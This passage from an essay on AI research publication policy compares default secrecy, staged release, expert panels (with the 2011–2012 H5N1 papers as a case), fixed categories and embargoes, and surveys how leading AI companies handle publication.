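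Rules can be too narrow, and people adapt to them. Korobkin imagines a law against noise above 100 decibels and a man who plays his stereo at 99, next to his sleeping neighbour's window. If a rule requires review only for papers that report better benchmark scores, some authors will stop reporting benchmark scores.

If a rule allows exceptions, somebody has to judge when to make one. Suppose that withholding one of the 90 harmless papers in the earlier example would lose 30 units of value instead of 1. Withholding everything would then lose 119 units. An exception for this paper avoids 30 of those, but other researchers will ask for exceptions too. If one harmful paper gets through as a result, the group is still 10 units better off than with no exceptions, but if two get through, it is 10 units worse off.

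According to Korobkin, a rule with exceptions is still a rule if people can tell beforehand when the exceptions apply. It gradually becomes a standard, which calls for case-by-case judgement, as officials add exceptions that nobody could have predicted. At the extreme, a court might say that mothers get custody of their children after a divorce, but examine all of a family's circumstances before deciding each case. The court is then using judgement, even if the law is worded as a rule.

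Sunstein observes that people who cannot keep a resolution do the work of making it and then still have to decide each case. An author who privately resolves to withhold all work on training methods, but reconsiders after every good result, gains nothing from the resolution.

A group can keep more of a rule's advantages by listing the exceptions in advance, such as warnings about failed safety methods, and by having someone other than the author decide whether one applies. That person still has to use judgement, but only in the few cases where somebody asks for an exception, and they don't stand to gain from the paper.

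## What arrangements lie between the two?

Most policies in use fix part of the decision in advance and leave the rest to judgement. A group can fix what happens if nobody argues for release, which kinds of work need a review, who reads a result first, who has the final word, or how long a result has to wait before publication. Many groups combine several of these.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Where it breaks |
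|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default with exceptions | Whoever may grant an exception | When somebody asks | The argument for an exception | Nobody asks, or everybody does |
| Fixed categories | Whoever writes the list | Before the work starts | The kind of work | Dangerous work fits no category |
| Graduated release | The author, at each step | As readers respond | Comments from earlier readers | A reader passes the result on |
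| Reviewer or panel | Somebody other than the author | Often once a paper is ready | The paper and expert advice | Answers come slowly, or advisers have a stake |
| Fixed delay | Nobody, once the rule exists | On a set date | None | One length cannot suit every paper |

### Conjecture's secrecy by default

Like MIRI, Conjecture chose to withhold research by default. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, adopted in 2022, covers only information that could bring AGI closer. Conjecture published the policy's detailed rules for exceptions, hoping that outsiders would hold it to them and that organisations with similar rules could talk more freely.

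Conjecture classes every project as secret, private or public. Only listed individuals may know about a secret project. Only certain groups may know about a private one, though these can include people at other alignment organisations. Anyone may know about a public project, but Conjecture still asks its staff to use discretion. The company labels whole projects where it can, because people keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. As a result, some harmless ideas become secret along with the dangerous ones.

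At Conjecture, one person, the infohazard coordinator, knows about every secret and private project. The company gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, who chooses each new project's level with the project's leader. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably improve capabilities starts secret. Anyone can ask for any other project to be made secret, and Leahy has to agree unless he can show that the matter needs more thought.

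Release is much harder. A secret project becomes private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. Before anything private becomes public, all the members must agree and persuade a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Christiano and Yudkowsky, among others, for that role.

The company restricts secrets even among its own staff, and it explains why with a calculation. If 30 people each keep a secret with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that all of them keep it is p^30. That is 74% if p is 99%, 21% if p is 95%, and 4% if p is 90%. For a team of five, the chance is 77% if p is 95%. If colleagues tend to be careful or careless together, a large group would do somewhat better than the formula predicts, but small teams would still be safer.

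Requiring unanimous agreement causes the opposite problem. Suppose each member of a team has a 95% chance of agreeing to release a harmless result. A team of three would release it 86% of the time, but a team of ten only 60%. One commenter noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people at Conjecture learn it, and considered this a minor bug.

A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, worried more about speed. They wanted one person to be responsible for each decision, and expected consultations with outsiders to take months instead of days. A busy coordinator could also hold up research, so the commenter suggested deadlines for Leahy's answers, such as the same day for requests to share a private project, two days for requests to add a person to a secret one, and five working days for requests to change a project's level. The commenter also thought Leahy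 would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew everything he knew.

Leahy had defended a default of secrecy before the policy came out. He wanted people to share information deliberately, and did not want to make publication as hard as possible. The default gives them time to think, and they can still publish afterwards.

Another commenter objected that all this describes a process but hardly specifies which information is dangerous. Conjecture gives five examples. Three are code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. The other two are disclosures that Conjecture uses, or wants to use, a published technique for this purpose, which would draw attention to the technique. Goodfire's work on hallucinations is hard to classify because it made grading a model's answers much cheaper, and the coordinator and the project's leader would have to decide whether that counts as faster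 training. They would face the same question as Byrnes. Conjecture has established who decides and what happens in the meantime, but not how they should decide.

Ordinary employees also have to use judgement. Conjecture tells them to treat an idea as dangerous until they have checked with the project's leader, but lets them discuss it freely if it would help alignment and has only a very small chance of improving capabilities. They have to estimate that chance first.

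Conjecture expected secrecy to strain employees emotionally, and saw this partly as a security problem, because stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak. It considered making sure everyone had at least one project that wasn't secret, and letting employees tell a trusted friend the outline of a project without the technical details, but it promised neither. It expected a written policy to reduce the strain, since employees would no longer have to improvise an arrangement for each secret or lose goodwill by keeping one.

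### Showing a result to a few people first

Conjecture sorts projects mainly when they begin. An author with a finished result can instead share it with a few readers first, then with more as it proves harmless.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend doing this for work with high capabilities potential and publishing the rest widely. An author therefore has to sort the work by risk first. Basic insights into how networks function carry the most risk, because they can lead to new designs or new ways of training. Methods that detect something inside a model, such as probes, carry less risk, and another example of a known finding carries very little. Hobbhahn and Chan advise an author who is unsure to ask someone more senior.

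The 2023 advice about probes was reasonable at the time, but Goodfire has since used probes as a reward in training. A probe may still be fairly safe to publish if it detects something nobody would want to train for, but one that detects good work should be reviewed more carefully.

Sharing a result with a small group first can preserve much of the benefit, because most of the direct help to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. Suppose that 30 trusted readers would bring 60% of the benefit to safety and only 5% of the harm (these proportions are invented). In an earlier example from the simple model, the net benefit b was 0.15 and the harm h was 0.2, so publishing lost 0.05 a month. Showing the result only to the 30 readers gains 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.08 a month, which is better than publishing or telling nobody.

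This assumes that no reader leaks the result. Suppose a leak has the same effects as immediate publication. If each of the 30 readers has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the average value falls to about 0.05 a month. At 95% it is about −0.02, which is worse than telling nobody. The break-even point is about 97%. Few authors know their readers well enough to tell 95% from 99%, so a smaller circle is usually safer, even if it brings less benefit.

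Hobbhahn and Chan set no test for when a result should reach the next group. The obvious evidence to use is the first readers' comments. If several competent engineers among them have tried to find a way to improve a model with the result and failed, the author has learned something they could not have learned by thinking about the risk alone. But a result can also stay with its first readers because everybody has moved on to other work. An author can prevent this by setting a date to reconsider.

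Sharing research with a limited circle first usually leaves out newcomers, which gives them less to learn from and build on. It also depends on trust between organisations that may have no formal agreement. Lucius, a researcher whose opinions appear in the post, wanted the field to set up confidentiality agreements early, even if only a sense of honour enforced them, because doing so later could use up precious time. In the comments, James Payor imagined a website where authors choose their readers, and a legal document in which readers promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission, though he could not quite picture it working.

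Readers also need to know how long a promise of secrecy lasts. One LessWrong writer proposed that people should keep an idea private if the person who told them considers it dangerous, even if they themselves think the danger is absurd. The obligation would end when they would have found the idea on their own, so a reader who was a week away from it would stay silent for a week. Authors could then safely confide in sceptics, whose criticism they may need most. But readers would have to estimate how long they would have taken to find the idea, and those who want to talk have a motive to underestimate.

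### An expert panel and the bird flu papers

An author who distrusts their own judgement can leave the decision to a panel. Biologists have more experience of this than AI researchers, and one of their cases is unusually well documented.

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies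 for Research Using Pathogens*).

In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend publishing the papers without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Researchers who needed those details would get them separately. The journals agreed, although *Science* first wanted a written plan from the government for providing access, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012).

The board changed its recommendation at the end of March 2012. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications.

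NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded from the revised papers that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could misuse the information right away. New data from the field also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a dangerous strain. The minority thought the virus in Fouchier's paper did spread through the air and was about as dangerous as the original, and they doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data soon.

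New evidence was only part of the reason for the change. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. A member who preferred partial publication to full publication, and full publication to none, would then have switched to full publication even if they considered the papers just as dangerous as before.

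Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote in a leaked letter that the officials who organised the meeting had designed the agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred". The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect them. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) also reports his complaint that nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken.

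Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health, which had organised the meeting, denied this, saying that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and had not commented on it, and that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had represented surveillance. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) adds that, after the board's first recommendation, officials had concluded they could not develop a secure way to share the details quickly, if at all.

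The votes cannot show how much each of these things mattered, or whether publication was right. But outsiders could read and debate what the majority and the minority believed, which they can't do when an author decides alone. The case also shows that a panel depends on other people to choose its experts and carry out its recommendations. An AI laboratory that wants to publish a paper without its sensitive parts should first set up a way to share those parts, or its reviewers may have to choose between publishing the whole paper and publishing none of it.

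A panel that judges papers one at a time can approve a series of small steps that it would have rejected as a whole. The board had judged two papers, but Fouchier told the March meeting that he had already found another mutation, which was not in his manuscript. Osterholm asked what would be different when the next, slightly changed paper arrived.

### Sorting research before it starts

By the time the board saw the papers, the teams had done the experiments and written them up. The board said that officials should identify dangerous work early, and a US policy issued the same week tried to do so with fixed categories. Epstein describes two lists, one of 15 dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus, and one of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. A research proposal needed closer scrutiny if it involved an item from each list. Officials then judged whether the work was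 dangerous, weighed its risks and benefits, and could refuse to fund it.

The categories determined only which research needed a decision, which can save a great deal of work. Holtcamp cites two studies of how much research a first screening would flag. In one, investigators flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress summaries, or about 100. In the other, they flagged 1.6% of 734 projects, or about 12, and a closer look found that nobody could readily use any of those to harm the public. If AI research were similar, a laboratory would need to examine only a few papers in a hundred. But the share would probably be higher, because most life scientists don't work with dangerous viruses, whereas much of AI research aims to make models more capable.

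Lists also miss some risky research. Researchers once created a mousepox virus that killed mice normally resistant to the disease, and somebody might use the same technique to make smallpox deadlier. The list of 15 agents includes smallpox but not mousepox. In 1943 the botanist Arthur Galston published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner, and military researchers later used it to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. No list of weapons research would have included his topic. Similarly, an AI laboratory that reviewed only papers that change how models train and report better benchmark scores would not have reviewed the induction-head work, which did neither.

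Officials can extend a list, but they usually do so only in response to an event. In February 2013 the US health department adopted a stricter review for certain experiments with H5N1. After Chinese authorities reported deaths that year from a different bird flu, H7N9, the department extended the review to that virus in August. An AI laboratory can react faster than a government, but it may still fail to foresee a new use for an old method.

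Categories also need precise wording. US officials used "gain-of-function" for experiments that make a virus more dangerous, although biologists use it for any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Epstein thinks the ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for a decade. "Capabilities research" could cause similar trouble, since it can mean anything from training models faster to making them more truthful.

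The US government adopted a default with exceptions in 2014, when it stopped funding certain experiments with influenza and two other kinds of virus. The head of an agency could still exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". A project that was necessary but could wait for the new policy did not qualify. An AI group that withholds research by default could similarly release a warning about a failing safety method at once, and hold a useful but less pressing result for a proper review.

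Unlike a later review, a decision made before funding can prevent a dangerous experiment, so nobody has to keep its results secret. The health department's 2013 rules for H5N1 even required that researchers expect to share their results widely. Casper and Nanda give similar advice. Its drawback is that people have to choose before they know what they will find.

### Waiting a fixed time

A group can also publish everything after a fixed delay. In the simple model, this is never the best choice, because the delay shrinks gains and losses alike. If others would publish a result in 12 months and its author waits 6, publication has half its effect, so +1.2 becomes +0.6 and −0.6 becomes −0.3. Publishing at once is better if the expected net effect is positive, and not publishing at all is better if it is negative. The same is true of a mixed collection of papers.

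A delay can still make sense for reasons the model leaves out. During the wait, the group can show the result privately to safety researchers, or let developers fix a weakness before it becomes public. The harm may also shrink with time, for example if a method works only on models that companies will soon replace. A fixed date also helps people plan, since a doctoral student can more easily accept waiting six months for a paper to come out than not knowing whether it ever will.

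It is hard to choose one length of delay for all results, because any fixed delay covers the largest share of the lead time for the results that matter least in the simple model. Six months is longer than the 130 days between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, so it may cover the whole lead time for an improvement that rivals are already looking for. For an obscure idea that nobody else would find for ten years, six months is only a twentieth of the lead time and makes little difference.

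Delays can also last longer than planned. In January 2012 the bird flu researchers agreed to stop their most controversial experiments for 60 days to allow time for public debate. They did not declare the pause over until a year later.

### What the leading companies do

Google DeepMind has reportedly combined a delay with stricter review. In 2025, seven current and former researchers there told the Financial Times that new vetting and bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. They said the company wanted to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, the six-month embargo applies to work the company considers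 strategic. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today. These outlets all rely on the same investigation, so they don't confirm each other.

The choice of papers suggests commercial reasons played a large part. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. Such a paper usually gives rivals no better way to train a model, and safety researchers would want to read it, so fear of speeding up AI can hardly explain the decision. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Its motive there is less clear, because publishing those weaknesses might help attackers.

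A company that finds a cheaper way to train AI models has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep the paper secret, and outsiders cannot tell which one led to the decision. But a company worried about safety also has a reason to show the paper to trusted safety researchers elsewhere, while a company protecting its lead has a reason not to. Whether anyone outside sees the paper is therefore better evidence of the company's motive than the secrecy itself.

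Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a focus on releasing safety research that is useful to the whole field. The company generally does not publish work on making models more capable, saying it does not want to speed up progress. This policy relies on fixed categories and has their usual weakness, which is that some safety research also improves models, as the induction-head work did. The policy also suits Anthropic commercially, since the company sells the models that its unpublished research improves. The stated reason may still be sincere, but the policy is not strong evidence of how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

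OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and that it expected sharing safety research to become more important. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing both competition and safety. It did not publish the training method for o1-preview in 2024 either.

Commercial secrecy can extend to research by outsiders. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they were concerned that the findings could reveal trade secrets. The concern is plausible, because an evaluator may have to describe how a developer trained a model to explain why it failed. But a company with that control could also suppress a finding that is merely embarrassing.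 A reviewer without a stake in the product could remove the sensitive technical details and still let the evaluator report the failure.

Withholding a model is a separate decision from withholding a method. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of both companies worry about releasing some of their newest models. A company could withhold such a model and still publish the method for making it, which would help rivals build their own. It could also sell access to a model and keep its training secret.

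Some Chinese developers publish more, as DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy protects a lead only temporarily, and that publishing helps a company attract talented people. These reasons are also commercial, or at least not about safety. They apply especially to a company that is behind, since it has less of a lead to protect and can gain more reputation by publishing. DeepSeek might publish less if it were clearly ahead.

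Smaller companies often publish nothing, whatever they think about safety. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a paper or preprint, according to 许 (2026) in the Chinese-language report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer, so it makes them look more secretive than they are.

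Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas has said that AI companies gain little by disclosing their advances, whereas drug companies can patent theirs and then publish. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody pays Google to use it. Most AI companies would therefore keep valuable methods secret even if nobody worried about safety. This matters to an outside author deciding whether to publish, because companies that read the paper will seldom share their own findings in return, and the author cannot tell whether they already have the result.

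### Whether researchers would accept review

Any form of review needs people willing to submit to it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. A strong majority thought machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harms before publishing it. They answered in 2019, when language models were much weaker and fewer researchers worked under commercial secrecy, so opinions may have changed. Those who favoured review may also disagree about what it should prevent, since someone worried about surveillance and someone worried about the arrival of AGI would both have said yes.

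Support in principle may not lead to much reviewing. A 2004 National Research Council report called attention to life sciences research that could be misused. David Resnik and colleagues later asked 400 journals how they handled such research. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy, Holtcamp reports, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term for them.
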